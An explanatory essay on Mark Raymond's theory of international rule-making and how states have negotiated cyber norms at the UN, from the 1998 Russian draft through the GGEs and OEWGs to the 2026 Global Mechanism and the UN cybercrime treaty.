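# Mark Raymond on norms of responsible state behavior in cyberspace

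## Who Mark Raymond is and how Raymond explains rule-making between states

Governments use computer networks to spy on each other, to steal from foreign companies and occasionally to cause damage. In August 2012, as Finnemore and Hollis recount in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), the Shamoon virus disabled about 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil producer. In 2015 an attack, possibly by Russia, cut power in Ukraine. Diplomats use the term "norms of responsible state behavior" for the standards that governments are trying to agree on for such conduct. A norm is a standard of behavior that a group regards as appropriate, whether or not it is legally binding, such as the rule that no state should attack another's power grid in peacetime. Governments negotiate many of these norms at the United Nations, but two governments can also agree on one between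 themselves. In 2015, for example, the United States and China agreed not to conduct cyber espionage for commercial gain.

Some governments have tried to write treaties instead. In the late 1990s Russia proposed an arms-control treaty for "information weapons". Western governments doubted it would work and suspected it would become an excuse to limit political speech. Russia and China in turn resisted the spread of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty sponsored by the Council of Europe, because they thought its cooperation duties intruded on their sovereignty. Such failures make norms look more attractive. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, adds that many Western governments and firms find treaty-making too slow for the technology, that US officials fear locking in a bad result, and that a political agreement needs no Senate vote. Mačák, in *From Cyber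 Norms to Cyber Rules* (2017), gives a less charitable explanation, that governments retreat to the vague word "norms" because they are reluctant to make law. Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024), in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, found that states were still avoiding formal multilateral cooperation while cyber operations grew more sophisticated.

Mark Raymond is a political scientist who studies how states make rules, including rules for cyberspace. Raymond joined the University of Oklahoma in 2014, has directed its Cyber Governance and Policy Center since 2017, and is now an associate professor of international relations there. In 2019 Raymond was a senior advisor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress set up to review American cybersecurity strategy. Oxford University Press published Raymond's main theoretical work, *Social Practices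 of Rule-Making in World Politics*, that year. The book is about how states make rules in general, and one of its four case studies covers cyberspace.

### Primary and secondary rules

Raymond works in the constructivist tradition of international relations, which explains what states do partly by the ideas and rules they share, as well as by their armies and economies. By 2019 constructivists had identified many ways norms change, including persuasion, socialization and contestation. According to the political scientist Miles Evers, they lacked an account of how a government knows which of these to attempt, and of why some attempts succeed while others fail. In *Review Essay 56*, Evers (2021) credits Raymond's book with supplying one.

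Raymond's account starts from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In *Is International Law a Hartian Legal System?*, Pavel (2018) summarizes Hart's theory as the view that law is a union of primary and secondary rules. Primary rules guide the behavior of the people subject to the law, and secondary rules guide officials in recognizing, changing and interpreting the primary ones. For example, a ban on theft is a primary rule, and the procedure by which a parliament may amend that ban is a secondary one. Evers gives an example of each from international politics. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons illustrates primary rules because it forbids certain conduct, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties illustrates secondary rules because it lays down how states make and alter treaties.

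Raymond treats secondary rules as practical knowledge that diplomats share and use. If a government wants other states to accept that nobody may attack hospital computers, it has to choose a form and a place for the proposal, such as a treaty, a UN resolution, or a reading of the existing law of war. Secondary rules narrow the choice, because every foreign ministry knows roughly which bodies can make which kinds of rule and who has to take part. The government then argues its case partly on procedure, claiming that it has chosen the right forum and that the new rule follows from one everybody already accepts. Other governments may object to the substance, but they may also complain that the sponsor left them out or is passing off a new rule as an interpretation of an old one. Whether they accept, amend or drop the proposal depends partly on how the sponsor handled procedure.

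Raymond's central prediction in *Social Practices of Rule-Making* is therefore that governments are more likely to accept a proposal if its sponsor presents it according to the relevant secondary rules, though doing so is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. He also expects secondary rules to shape the form and timing of changes, and diplomats who are good at procedure to get more of what they want.

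Hart would have hesitated to apply his theory to relations between states. In the last chapter of *The Concept of Law*, which Lefkowitz quotes, he describes international law as a set of primary rules with "no basic rule providing general criteria of validity", and therefore as less than a legal system. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has called that view "simply preposterous", and international law plainly does have rules about how treaties bind. Raymond's theory is compatible with either view, because it requires only that diplomats share some expectations about how rules are properly made, whether or not those expectations form a legal system in Hart's sense.

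### The four cases

Raymond tests the theory on the Concert of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars, the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, the public argument between al-Qaeda and the United States from 1996 to 2003, and the UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace. Evers calls these "hard" cases because they all concern international security, where most scholars expect material interests to override procedure.

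The first case shows the mechanism best. In 1814 France had just lost a war to most of Europe and had little to bargain with. But the victors had called for a congress of all the parties to the wars, so the French negotiator, Talleyrand, argued that a few of them could not settle its business and then present France with the result. France obtained equal standing at Vienna and in the great powers' later deliberations. Raymond also compares two proposals of the same period, the Tsar's Holy Alliance and the Quadruple Alliance. They were similar in substance, but only the Holy Alliance failed, and Raymond attributes part of the difference to how well each fitted the procedural rules of the day.

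In the Kellogg-Briand case, procedure led to a result that nobody had planned. French and American diplomats set out to write a treaty between their two countries, but because accepted practice favored multilateral agreements, they ended with a near-universal renunciation of war, except in self-defense or collective security. In the al-Qaeda case, both sides knew that they were going to fight and that they disagreed about who may make rules for the world, yet each kept criticizing the other's procedure and defending its own. Raymond takes this as a sign that people hold procedural rules with conviction. Evers infers from the contrast with the UN talks that parties will argue about procedure whether or not they agree on it, but that the argument changes rules only when they do agree.

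### How norms work

The Solarium Commission divided its work among task forces on deterrence, persistent engagement (the US strategy of continuous cyber operations against adversaries) and norms. In *Confronting the Ubiquity of Norms in Cyberspace and Cyber Governance*, an article for the website Lawfare, Raymond (2020) warned that this division could mislead people into thinking that a country can choose deterrence instead of norms. Raymond argues that it cannot, because a government that retaliates still has to persuade others that it had good reason to. The article also corrects several common misconceptions about norms.

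People often follow norms that no central authority enforces. Raymond's example is the internet's technical standards, which engineers and firms around the world observe. This is an easier case than state hacking, because a company that ignores the standards cuts itself off from the network, whereas a state that secretly breaks a promise not to hack may gain by it.

Norms need not be liberal. An analyst who sees a foreign government break Western standards may wrongly conclude that it has none, when it is following different ones. Norms also do not always favor peace. Article 51 of the UN Charter, for example, permits states to use force in self-defense. Raymond goes further, arguing that one can imagine a world in which the major powers regard regular, highly damaging cyberattacks as proper behavior. States would still be following norms in that world, even though it would be violent.

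Norms can also conflict with each other. A government under attack from servers in a neutral country has a right to defend itself and a duty to respect that country's sovereignty, and somebody has to decide which takes priority. Raymond concludes that a set of norms can exist without being complete and without everyone agreeing on it.

The last correction matters most for cyberspace, where states constantly break the supposed rules. Raymond argues that a broken norm can still have effects, because it gives other governments a basis for criticizing the breach and responding with criminal indictments, sanctions or force. Other norms govern how to establish that a breach occurred and what may follow. The 2014 US indictment of five Chinese hackers is an example of such a response. Finnemore explains it partly as an attempt to keep spying for commercial advantage from becoming accepted state behavior.

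In Raymond's account, norms can matter whether states keep or break them. Evidence that a norm does not matter would be a breach that nobody condemns, by a government that feels no need to deny or excuse it. The article does not spell out this test, but his account allows it.

Raymond therefore advises the United States to care less about winning a particular rule soon and more about building procedures that others regard as legitimate. Raymond also advises it to prefer soft law (agreed standards without legal force) because mistakes in soft law are easier to fix.

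### Finnemore and Hollis on building cyber norms

Martha Finnemore, a political scientist, and Duncan Hollis, a lawyer, had reached a similar view of cyber norms three years before Raymond's book. They complained that diplomats treated norms as products, as if writing down the right sentence made it real. They used the political scientist Peter Katzenstein's standard definition of norms as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". They found four ingredients in it: a group to which the norm applies, a behavior it concerns, a sense that the behavior is right or wrong, and an expectation that the group shares. Announcements cannot create that shared expectation. Finnemore points out that American officials condemned commercial cyber espionage for years, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies signed on.

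Finnemore and Hollis name two ways a group comes to share an expectation. Some norms grow out of habit, as when engineers keep using a protocol because everyone else does. Others begin with an entrepreneur, a person or organization that campaigns for a norm, as Henry Dunant, the founder of the Red Cross, did for the rules now central to the Geneva Conventions. Campaigners can spread a norm by offering incentives, by persuading, or by socialization, in which newcomers adopt a group's standards because they want to belong to it. Campaigners also choose whether to attach a norm to an existing institution or build a new one, and the choice has consequences. When governments put rules for surveillance software into the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control body with roots in the Cold War, critics objected that the rules favored security concerns over the needs of researchers and of people who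 respond to attacks.

Like Finnemore and Hollis, Raymond emphasizes process, but makes a narrower and riskier claim. Finnemore and Hollis list choices and decline to predict which will work; failure, they write, "may even be the dominant outcome". Raymond focuses on one part of the process, the procedural rules, and says in which direction they influence the result. Finnemore and Hollis also expect cyber norms to overlap "without clear hierarchies or processes for resolving conflicts", whereas Raymond would expect governments to turn to secondary rules when norms conflict, and so to argue about who has the standing to decide.

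### Procedure or power

Evers admired the book because it gave scholars of diplomatic practice something definite to look for, where earlier writers had spoken loosely of "background knowledge", and because it showed that skill with procedure is a kind of power. Evers had three main complaints. First, Raymond explains how secondary rules shape disputes over primary rules but has no theory of how secondary rules change, although states dispute those too. Second, all the cases come from the modern era, so the procedures vary too little to show what different ones would have produced. Third, Raymond says he will explain when states will contest a norm, adapt it or reject it outright, but does not do so.

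It is harder to separate the influence of procedure from that of power. Powerful states usually had a large hand in writing the procedures, and they can afford skilled diplomats. When a proposal follows the rules and also has strong backing, its success doesn't show which mattered. Talleyrand's success, for example, could also be explained by Britain and Austria's fear of Russian and Prussian gains in 1814. They wanted France as a counterweight, enough to sign a secret alliance with it in January 1815, so they had reason to let France in whatever the rules of the congress were. The comparison of the two alliances has a similar weakness because they also differed in content. The Quadruple Alliance committed four governments to act against a renewed French threat, while the Tsar's text was a pledge by monarchs to rule by Christian principles. The Kellogg-Briand case is better evidence, because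 if neither France nor the United States set out to get a near-universal treaty, their aims alone cannot explain why they got one.

Raymond came closest to an answer a year before Evers's review, in the abstract of a talk, the Balsillie School's *Social Practices of Rule-Making for International Law in the Cyber Domain* (2020). Raymond describes rule-making as "simultaneously rule-governed and politically contested", so procedure and power can both be causes. Raymond adds that if procedure shaped the outcome of a dispute as bitter as the one over cyberspace, it probably matters more in easier disputes. That is a fair inference about where else to look for the effect, but it does not help to measure the effect in the cyberspace dispute, where the doubt arose.

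The 1990s campaign to ban landmines suggests a sharper test of Raymond's theory. Finnemore cites it as a success for civil society groups and Canada over the objections of stronger states, which seems to support a theory that does not reduce outcomes to power. But the campaigners won by leaving the UN's Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision, and negotiating a treaty outside it. It is unclear whether they broke the relevant procedure or followed a different one. Raymond could reasonably reply that willing states have always been free to hold a treaty conference, but this makes his prediction easier to satisfy after the fact, since a winning proposal will nearly always have followed some accepted procedure. To predict a winner in advance, Raymond would have to specify which procedure counts when several are available, which is close to the theory of changing secondary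 rules that Evers found missing.

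## How states negotiated cyber norms at the United Nations

### The Russian draft and the first expert groups

The UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace began in 1998, when Russia submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly on how developments in information technology and telecommunications affect international security (Tean 2023). The Assembly handled it in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, so the subject started out as a kind of arms control. This suited Russia, which wanted a treaty on information weapons. The resolution passed without a vote and invited governments to send in their views, but it made no rules.

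The Assembly then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small committee of states that the Secretary-General appoints at the Assembly's request. Song and Pehamberger (2026) note that the Assembly used this format six times from 2004 on. According to Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace*, the five permanent members of the Security Council sat in every group, and a report required consensus, meaning that no member objected. The United States, Russia and China could therefore each block the text, while states without a seat had no vote on it. The first group, which had 15 members, ended without a report, and the second agreed on a short one in 2010.

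Governments did not at first treat the groups as serious negotiations. *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy* records that they often sent technical specialists or academics to the first two. By the fifth group, which ended in 2017, the leading states had finally realized that they needed people who could negotiate.

### Why rivals agreed in 2013

The third group, which also had 15 member states, included the United States, Russia, China and India. In its 2013 report, the group stated that international law, especially the UN Charter, "is applicable and is essential to maintaining peace and stability" in the use of information technology. It named state sovereignty, human rights and the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state must answer for a wrongful act. The report made it harder for a government to argue that the Charter's ban on the use of force did not cover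 malware.

Raymond's 2019 book devotes a chapter, "Rules for State Conduct in the Cyber Domain", to these talks. In the book's introduction, he finds it puzzling that the rivals agreed at all, because relations between Russia and the industrial democracies were deteriorating sharply and disputes over internet governance and cybersecurity were getting worse. He argues that the diplomats were doing something familiar, "applying old rules to new cases". They all knew how to do that because foreign ministries do it constantly. The group turned down a Russian proposal for a new treaty and applied existing law instead, and countries with very different values and capabilities endorsed the choice. Raymond takes this as evidence that the accepted ways of making rules are robust.

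Raymond expected some governments to keep breaking the rules often despite the report. In his view, its main achievement was to settle which secondary rules (rules about making and applying other rules) governed the subject, so that states could identify and criticize violations more easily. He returned to the subject in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, "Social Practices of Rule-Making for International Law in the Cyber Domain".

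Using 2013 as evidence has two problems. First, relations between Russia and the West did get much worse, but the steepest decline followed the annexation of Crimea in March 2014, after the group had reported. Second, the group worked by consensus, so American opposition was enough to block the Russian treaty proposal, whatever the other members thought about the proper way to make rules. The proposal's rejection is therefore weak evidence of the influence of accepted practice.

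Russia and China could have let the group end without a report, as the first one had, and the veto does not explain why they accepted the alternative. Raymond's answer is more useful here. A government that refuses to apply the Charter to cyberspace has to explain why obligations it accepted long ago do not cover computer networks, which is awkward for a permanent member of the Security Council. But Russia and China also got a statement they wanted, that sovereignty applies. The text was general enough for each side to read its own priorities into it.

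### Eleven voluntary norms and the failure of 2017

The fourth group, of 20 states, reported in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea. *UN Norms*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this "a time of fading international comity", so the group's agreement is a harder test of Raymond's argument than the 2013 report and better support for it. The group wrote 11 norms, which Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* describes as voluntary and non-binding. Making them voluntary let the group avoid the old dispute about a treaty. The norms say, for example, that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations. The General Assembly then called on all UN members to be guided by the report, which gave a text by 20 governments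 much wider standing.

The fifth group, of 25 states, failed in 2017 to agree on how international law applies to cyberspace. Just Security traces the failure to three subjects. Some members objected to the term "self-defence", which would have confirmed that a cyberattack can justify a forcible response. Some objected to "international humanitarian law", the law that limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. The group also disagreed about countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. For example, a state might disable a foreign server that another government is using for an illegal attack.

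Years later, China and Russia were still resisting references to humanitarian law. They argued that merely mentioning it would legitimize state cyberattacks, according to *The UN's Permanent Process on Cybersecurity Faces an Uphill Battle* (Pavlova and Painter, 2025). Pavlova and Christopher Painter, formerly the top cyber diplomat at the US State Department, reply that the law exists to protect civilians during wars without legitimizing the wars.

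The failure of the proposal to mention self-defense is awkward for Raymond's account. The members had agreed in 2013 that the whole Charter applies, and the Charter includes the right of self-defense, so the proposal was about as well grounded in procedure as a proposal can be. Raymond says only that following the secondary rules makes success more likely, so the failure does not refute him, but it suggests that the earlier agreement depended heavily on leaving the contentious applications open. The failure also came just when governments had started sending better negotiators, who can help a government block an agreement as well as reach one.

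### Two resolutions in 2018

After 2017, governments could not agree on a format for further talks, so the General Assembly created two. On December 5, 2018, it adopted resolution 73/27, sponsored by Russia, which set up an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG). On December 22, it adopted resolution 73/266, sponsored by the United States, which set up a sixth Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Many governments voted for both. Since 1998, the Assembly had never before passed two resolutions on the subject instead of one, according to *Building Cyber Peace While Preparing for Cyber War*.

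The two groups differed most visibly in membership. According to ASIL's *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*, the new GGE had 25 states, chosen for geographical balance and including the five permanent members of the Security Council, while the OEWG was open to every interested state. About 170 governments without a GGE seat could now speak, propose text and object to it.

Both groups were to discuss norms, international law, confidence-building measures (such as exchanging contact details so that officials can reach each other in a crisis) and help for countries with weak defenses. The OEWG's mandate was broader, and ENSURED's *Regulating Cyberspace* lists cyber threats and global IT security among the additions. Resolution 73/27 also allowed the OEWG to change the 2015 norms or add new ones. Its sponsors also had the group study a regular UN forum on the subject, which started the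 discussion that led to a permanent body.

The General Assembly creates forums by majority vote, so a large coalition can decide who sits in a forum and what it discusses. But once the forum exists, it works by consensus. Moving from 25 states to all 193 therefore gave many more governments both influence over the text and the power to block it.

A year later, Raymond wrote about the split in a *Washington Post* article with Justin Sherman, a fellow at the think tank New America. In *The U.N. passed a Russia-backed cybercrime resolution*, Sherman and Raymond (2019) argue that Russia and China built support for the OEWG by criticizing the GGE as insufficiently open and inclusive. The OEWG's open membership then let the two countries use what Sherman and Raymond call an emerging majority of governments in favor of state control of the internet, which they could not do in the GGE. Sherman and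 Raymond also point out that the OEWG's mandate refers to renewed attempts at a treaty. Writing alone in 2020, Raymond cites the two parallel groups as an example of how governments use terms of reference, membership and voting rules to advance their interests. He expected Russia and China to get better at this as they mastered procedures that Western democracies had dominated since 1945.

The 2018 vote fits Raymond's theory well. Russia had made little progress in twenty years with its proposed treaty, which concerned substance, but it won quickly with a proposal about procedure. It argued that all states should make the rules that apply to all states, and the United States could hardly call that argument illegitimate. Governments outside the GGE had a plain interest in getting a seat, so their votes don't prove that they acted on the principle.

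The claim about an emerging majority has held up less well. Open membership gave Russia a forum it preferred but not control over the results, because a majority cannot impose a text on a body that works by consensus. It has also been unclear whether Russia has a majority for its main aim, a new treaty. Pavlova and Painter report that most developing and uncommitted states appear unwilling to start negotiating one, and that both camps prefer consensus because each fears losing a vote.

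The split also complicates Evers's view that the UN talks were a case of agreement on secondary rules. In 2018 states disagreed over one such rule, about who should take part in making norms. But they still agreed that the General Assembly could settle the matter by vote, and both sides accepted the result and joined both groups. This more basic agreement is probably why the talks split in two without collapsing.

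### The 2021 reports

Both groups reached consensus in 2021, the OEWG in March and the GGE in May. The OEWG reaffirmed the eleven norms, so all UN members had now endorsed a text that 20 governments had written. Many Western diplomats had opposed the OEWG process, but this endorsement was a considerable gain for the norms they favored.

The UN report by the 25 experts covered threats, norms, international law and confidence-building measures. It also noted that international humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, an issue that had contributed to the previous group's failure. The OEWG's agreed text left that body of law out. More cautious wording, that the law applies "only" in armed conflict, helped the smaller group of experts agree on this point.

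The GGE's members could not resolve all their disagreements about law, so they published their national views side by side in an official UN compendium. Australia, for example, wrote that the Charter applies "in its entirety". Publishing these views lets states learn how others interpret the law even when they cannot agree on a common interpretation. Pavlova and Painter report that by 2025 half of the UN's members had published positions on international law in cyberspace, individually or jointly.

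### The second working group and the Global Mechanism

Before the first OEWG had finished, Russia obtained a General Assembly vote for a second one, to run from 2021 to 2025. The second group continued its work during Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Iran and Russia held up its interim reports until the last minute to get their views featured more prominently. The group agreed on eight new confidence-building measures and set up a global directory of contact points for use in emergencies.

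It got much less done on norms and law. The chair drafted a checklist to help governments put the norms into practice, but Russia blocked it, along with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Cuba and a few others. Russia wanted to negotiate binding commitments instead. It also objected to discussing in detail how to protect critical infrastructure, which it compared to "being forced to publicly discuss your chess strategy mid-game".

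Much of the negotiation was about what should replace the OEWG. France led a group that wanted a Programme of Action, a permanent forum for carrying out the existing norms, while Russia wanted a path to a treaty. On July 11, 2025 the delegations accepted the chair's third draft, which created a single permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Its full name combines the subject of Russia's 1998 draft, technological developments that affect international security, with the language of the norms, "advancing responsible State behaviour". Pavlova and Painter see such long titles as a sign that delegations have put opposing views next to each other without reconciling them.

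The Global Mechanism is open to all UN members and decides by consensus on procedure and substance. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes a five-year cycle, with a plenary meeting and meetings of two thematic groups in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. One group deals with specific security problems and the other with helping states build their defenses.

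The Global Mechanism's first substantive session took place in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026, chaired by Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. Delegations adopted the agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries without objection, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). They discussed ransomware, undersea cables, commercial spyware and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. López named Australia and Egypt to lead the first thematic group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the second. Some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, argued that such appointments need the explicit consent of all members. The dispute was over who has the authority to choose the leaders, with little objection to those chosen. Raymond's work would lead one to expect this kind of dispute.

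The other procedural fight was over whether companies, researchers and civil society groups could attend formal meetings. A single state can keep any of them out without giving a reason. Microsoft applied to attend all 11 sessions of the OEWG and was never admitted. Canada and Chile, supported by more than 40 states, had proposed letting members overrule these objections by a vote, but Russia and China prevented it. According to EU Cyber Direct, states blocked 50 of 92 applicants in the Global Mechanism's first round. Governments that defend the objections correctly point out that states agreed to the procedure by consensus in 2025. Russia secured the creation of the OEWG in 2018 by arguing that the GGE was too exclusive, but it now benefits from a rule that keeps others out, and Western governments now argue for inclusion.

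Since July the chair has circulated a proposed topic for the thematic groups, plans for a pool of experts and, on November 16, a set of guiding questions. The groups are due to first meet from December 7 to 11, 2026. Delegations still disagree about whether experts may speak at these informal meetings if states have barred their organizations from the plenary.

### Lasting procedures and new substance

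In 2020, Raymond advised the United States to put effective and legitimate processes ahead of specific short-term results. The UN now has a lasting process that is fairly legitimate, since every member can take part and accepted its creation. Its effectiveness is much less certain. The norms are still the eleven from 2015, and Pavlova and Painter say that progress on norms and law since then has been sporadic and has in some respects gone backward. They call making decisions only by consensus "a recipe for failure" that benefits Russia and China.

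That judgment is too harsh in one respect because, as they themselves point out, the consensus rule also makes it extremely unlikely that Russia's treaty will advance in the new forum. A government that is broadly content with the 2015 norms, as the United States was for most of this period, can tolerate deadlock more easily than one that wants to replace them. American diplomats opposed a separate thematic group on international law, apparently because they feared that Russia would use it to prepare a treaty proposal. But Russia could still take a treaty to the General Assembly and seek a majority there, as it did with the cybercrime convention.

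The record also suggests that a legitimate procedure may not be a productive one, so a government following Raymond's advice would sometimes have to choose between them. His 2020 article does not address this difficulty. The small, closed and temporary groups wrote nearly all the substance, in 2013 and 2015, and the open ones mainly gave it wider support. Deadlines also seem to have helped. EU Cyber Direct argues that the approaching end of each OEWG session forced states to agree on a text, and that a permanent forum will need another source of urgency. It expects the Mechanism to produce practical work, such as a contact directory that functions in a crisis, but few new norms. Format does not explain all of the difference in output, since the closed group of 2017 also failed and relations between the major powers have become far worse since 2015.

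Raymond could fairly say that a few months is too short a time to test advice about the long run. The first scheduled chance to change how the Mechanism works is the review conference in its fifth year, but the consensus rule lets any state refuse to give up its veto there. Pavlova and Painter suggest avoiding the consensus rule by holding a General Assembly vote to end the single-state veto over outside organizations throughout the First Committee. Many governments think they would win such a vote, but they have not yet called one because they fear reopening the compromises that created the forum.

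## Russian, Chinese and US approaches to control of the internet

Western governments use the word "cybersecurity" mainly for protecting computers and networks. Russian and Chinese officials want that too, but they also treat information itself, such as foreign news or a protest organizer's posts, as a possible threat to the state. This difference causes much of the disagreement over forums and treaties at the UN. If information can threaten a state, each state can claim a right to control the internet and the information on it within its territory, a view known as internet sovereignty.

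### Three positions

Russia's government calls its aim "information security". Sukumar and Basu (2024), in *Back to the territorial state*, trace the term to a Russian doctrine of 2000, which tasks the government with protecting the state, society and the individual against internal and external threats. Sherman (2023), in *Chinese and Russian Efforts to Undermine the Global Internet*, attributes the policy partly to officials' fear of "color revolutions", the popular uprisings that toppled several governments in Russia's neighborhood. At home, Russia filters content and makes companies store data inside the country. A 2019 law provides for centralized routing of internet traffic and a national domain name system. Abroad, Russia wants a treaty that would bar states from using information to undermine each other's political, economic and social systems. Such a treaty could prohibit foreign-funded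 news sites as well as malware.

China's government has spoken of cyber sovereignty since a 2010 white paper. Sukumar and Basu find two main ideas in the concept. The first is that the state should manage information in its territory, including what foreign companies do there, and that governments should make the rules for the internet through the UN. The second is that states are equal in cyberspace and should not interfere in each other's internal affairs. The second idea can appeal to governments that do not want a Chinese-style firewall, because equality and non-interference are already principles of the UN Charter.

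The United States has said it wants an "open, free, global, interoperable, reliable, and secure Internet", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test*. It has favored multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups make rules alongside governments. Opponents of a Russian-style treaty argued that state control would harm human rights and innovation, according to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026). Sukumar and Basu point out that open networks also serve US interests by giving American companies access to foreign markets and Western intelligence agencies an advantage in a domain their countries largely built.

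Russia and China agree more on what they oppose than on how to behave. China has large technology companies that sell abroad, so it wants some influence over technical standards and has reason to avoid operations that would disrupt the global internet. Russia has much less to lose, and its hackers have carried out a wider range of destructive operations. At home, China built centralized technical controls early, whereas Russia has relied more on laws and regulations, though it has increasingly copied Chinese methods.

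In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American surveillance and hacking around the world. Sherman and Raymond argue in their 2019 *Washington Post* article, *The U.N. passed a Russia-backed cybercrime resolution*, that the leaks undermined the American claim that the internet lies outside state control. The United States looked hypocritical because its own agencies had used the network for state purposes on a huge scale. They also blame disinformation, ransomware, a turn away from liberal democracy in some countries, and weak American leadership on internet freedom.

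They do not estimate how much each factor mattered, and support for state control was already strong before Snowden. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, 89 governments signed revised telecommunications regulations that the United States rejected, partly because it opposed any role for an intergovernmental body in running the internet. Snowden's leaks probably embarrassed the American side more than they created opposition to it.

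### Authoritarian multilateralism

Raymond's theory of rule-making gives a reason to doubt many scholars' assumption that multilateral diplomacy, in which many states negotiate common rules, naturally favors liberal democracies. If success depends partly on knowing how to word a resolution, pick a committee and line up sponsors, a dictatorship's diplomats can learn these skills as well as anyone else's. Sherman and Raymond use the term "authoritarian multilateralism" for the use of multilateral institutions, long associated with liberal democracy, to advance illiberal aims.

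Raymond and Sherman (2023) developed the idea of authoritarian multilateralism in the academic journal *Contemporary Security Policy*. Their article, *Authoritarian multilateralism in the global cyber regime complex*, applies it to the loosely connected and partly overlapping rules and bodies that govern the internet. A government that loses in one body can often try another. Sukumar and Basu cite the article for three tactics that Russia and China use: supporting decisions by consensus, limiting the participation of private groups, and stacking the agenda with illiberal initiatives.

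Daniëlle Flonk and Maria Debre describe similar behavior in a 2025 paper, summarized in the Hitotsubashi Institute for Advanced Study's *Hollow Multilateralism* (2026). They argue that autocracies use liberal language to empty established norms of their content while helping to exclude non-state actors from international institutions. Flonk's *Emerging illiberal norms* (2021) criticizes research on norms for ignoring illiberal ones and treats Russia and China as norm entrepreneurs for state control of online content.

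One difficulty with calling this diplomacy authoritarian is that its methods are ordinary. Every capable foreign ministry looks for a favorable forum, and the United States did so in 2018 when it sponsored a new expert group alongside Russia's open-ended working group. Only the aims make the diplomacy authoritarian, so showing that it works means showing that the aims were illiberal and that the diplomats achieved them. The UN cybercrime treaty is the best test so far because Russia took it from a first draft to a signing ceremony.

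### Undecided states and the 2019 vote

Russia helped negotiate the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, but never signed it. Russia objected to a provision that in some cases lets investigators access data in another country without that government's permission. Alexander Seger, who ran the Council's committee on the treaty, thinks the Russians misread the provision, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. China complained that nobody had consulted it on the draft, and it thought such rules should be made at the UN.

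In 2016 Russia presented a draft of its own at a meeting of security agencies in St. Petersburg, held under the auspices of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It sent a version to the UN the next year. In 2018 it won a resolution that only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the subject. Brazil, Nigeria and India, all democracies, voted with Russia and China.

On November 18, 2019, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-backed resolution to start work on a treaty by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions. Abstentions don't count toward the result, but if every abstaining state had voted no, the resolution would have failed by 92 votes to 88. The full Assembly adopted it on December 27 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. This time, it would have failed if 20 of the abstaining states had voted no.

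Sherman and Raymond emphasize undecided states, which they see as the swing voters in the dispute. Some have not chosen between an open internet and a controlled one, some want to combine the two, and some lack the staff to evaluate complicated proposals. A small country's delegate may have to vote on cybercrime in the morning and on an unrelated issue in the afternoon.

The numbers support them, although winning over Russia's weak supporters was at least as promising as winning over abstainers. In the November vote, the United States would have needed 31 of the 34 abstainers to outvote Russia. Persuading 16 of Russia's supporters to change sides would have had the same effect, because each switch would also have taken a vote from Russia.

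A vote for a resolution also doesn't show that a government shares its sponsor's views. Pavlova and her co-authors describe rival Russian and French resolutions on a permanent UN cyber forum. The resolutions contradicted each other in places, yet most states supported both. Many governments seem to vote yes because they are willing to talk, which is another reason to doubt the emerging majority that Sherman and Raymond described.

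After losing the vote, the United States and its allies had to choose between joining the talks, which would lend legitimacy to a process they had opposed on principle, and staying away, which would let Russia and China write the treaty without them. Sherman and Raymond did not say which was worse. The United States, the European countries and their partners joined the talks.

### What Russia asked for and what it got

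Russia opened the first negotiating session, in early 2022, by suggesting that the committee adopt Russia's complete draft. That draft covered almost any offense involving technology, including "extremist" activity and the use of data to mislead people. Sukumar and Basu went through six documents of states' proposals from February 2022 to September 2023 and found that Russia and China wanted much more than a cybercrime treaty. One group of proposals would have made it a crime to attack critical infrastructure or to conduct espionage through computer networks, which would have constrained Western intelligence agencies. Another group would have given states more power over companies, users and data.

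Russia and China wanted jurisdiction over users and data abroad when a crime affected their territory, and fewer human rights safeguards when police exchange data across borders. These aims are hard to reconcile with the principle that states should keep out of each other's affairs. Sukumar and Basu conclude that the two governments use sovereignty to pursue specific advantages as well as to protect themselves.

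Negotiators rejected most of the list. The committee approved a text by consensus on August 8, 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it that December. It covers a fairly narrow set of crimes, such as hacking and online fraud, and mostly follows the Budapest Convention. Just Security credits a coalition of democracies with largely determining the outcome, but notes that India, a democracy, had joined Russia, China and Iran in demanding extra offenses. During the talks, more countries joined the Budapest Convention, which Russia had hoped to replace.

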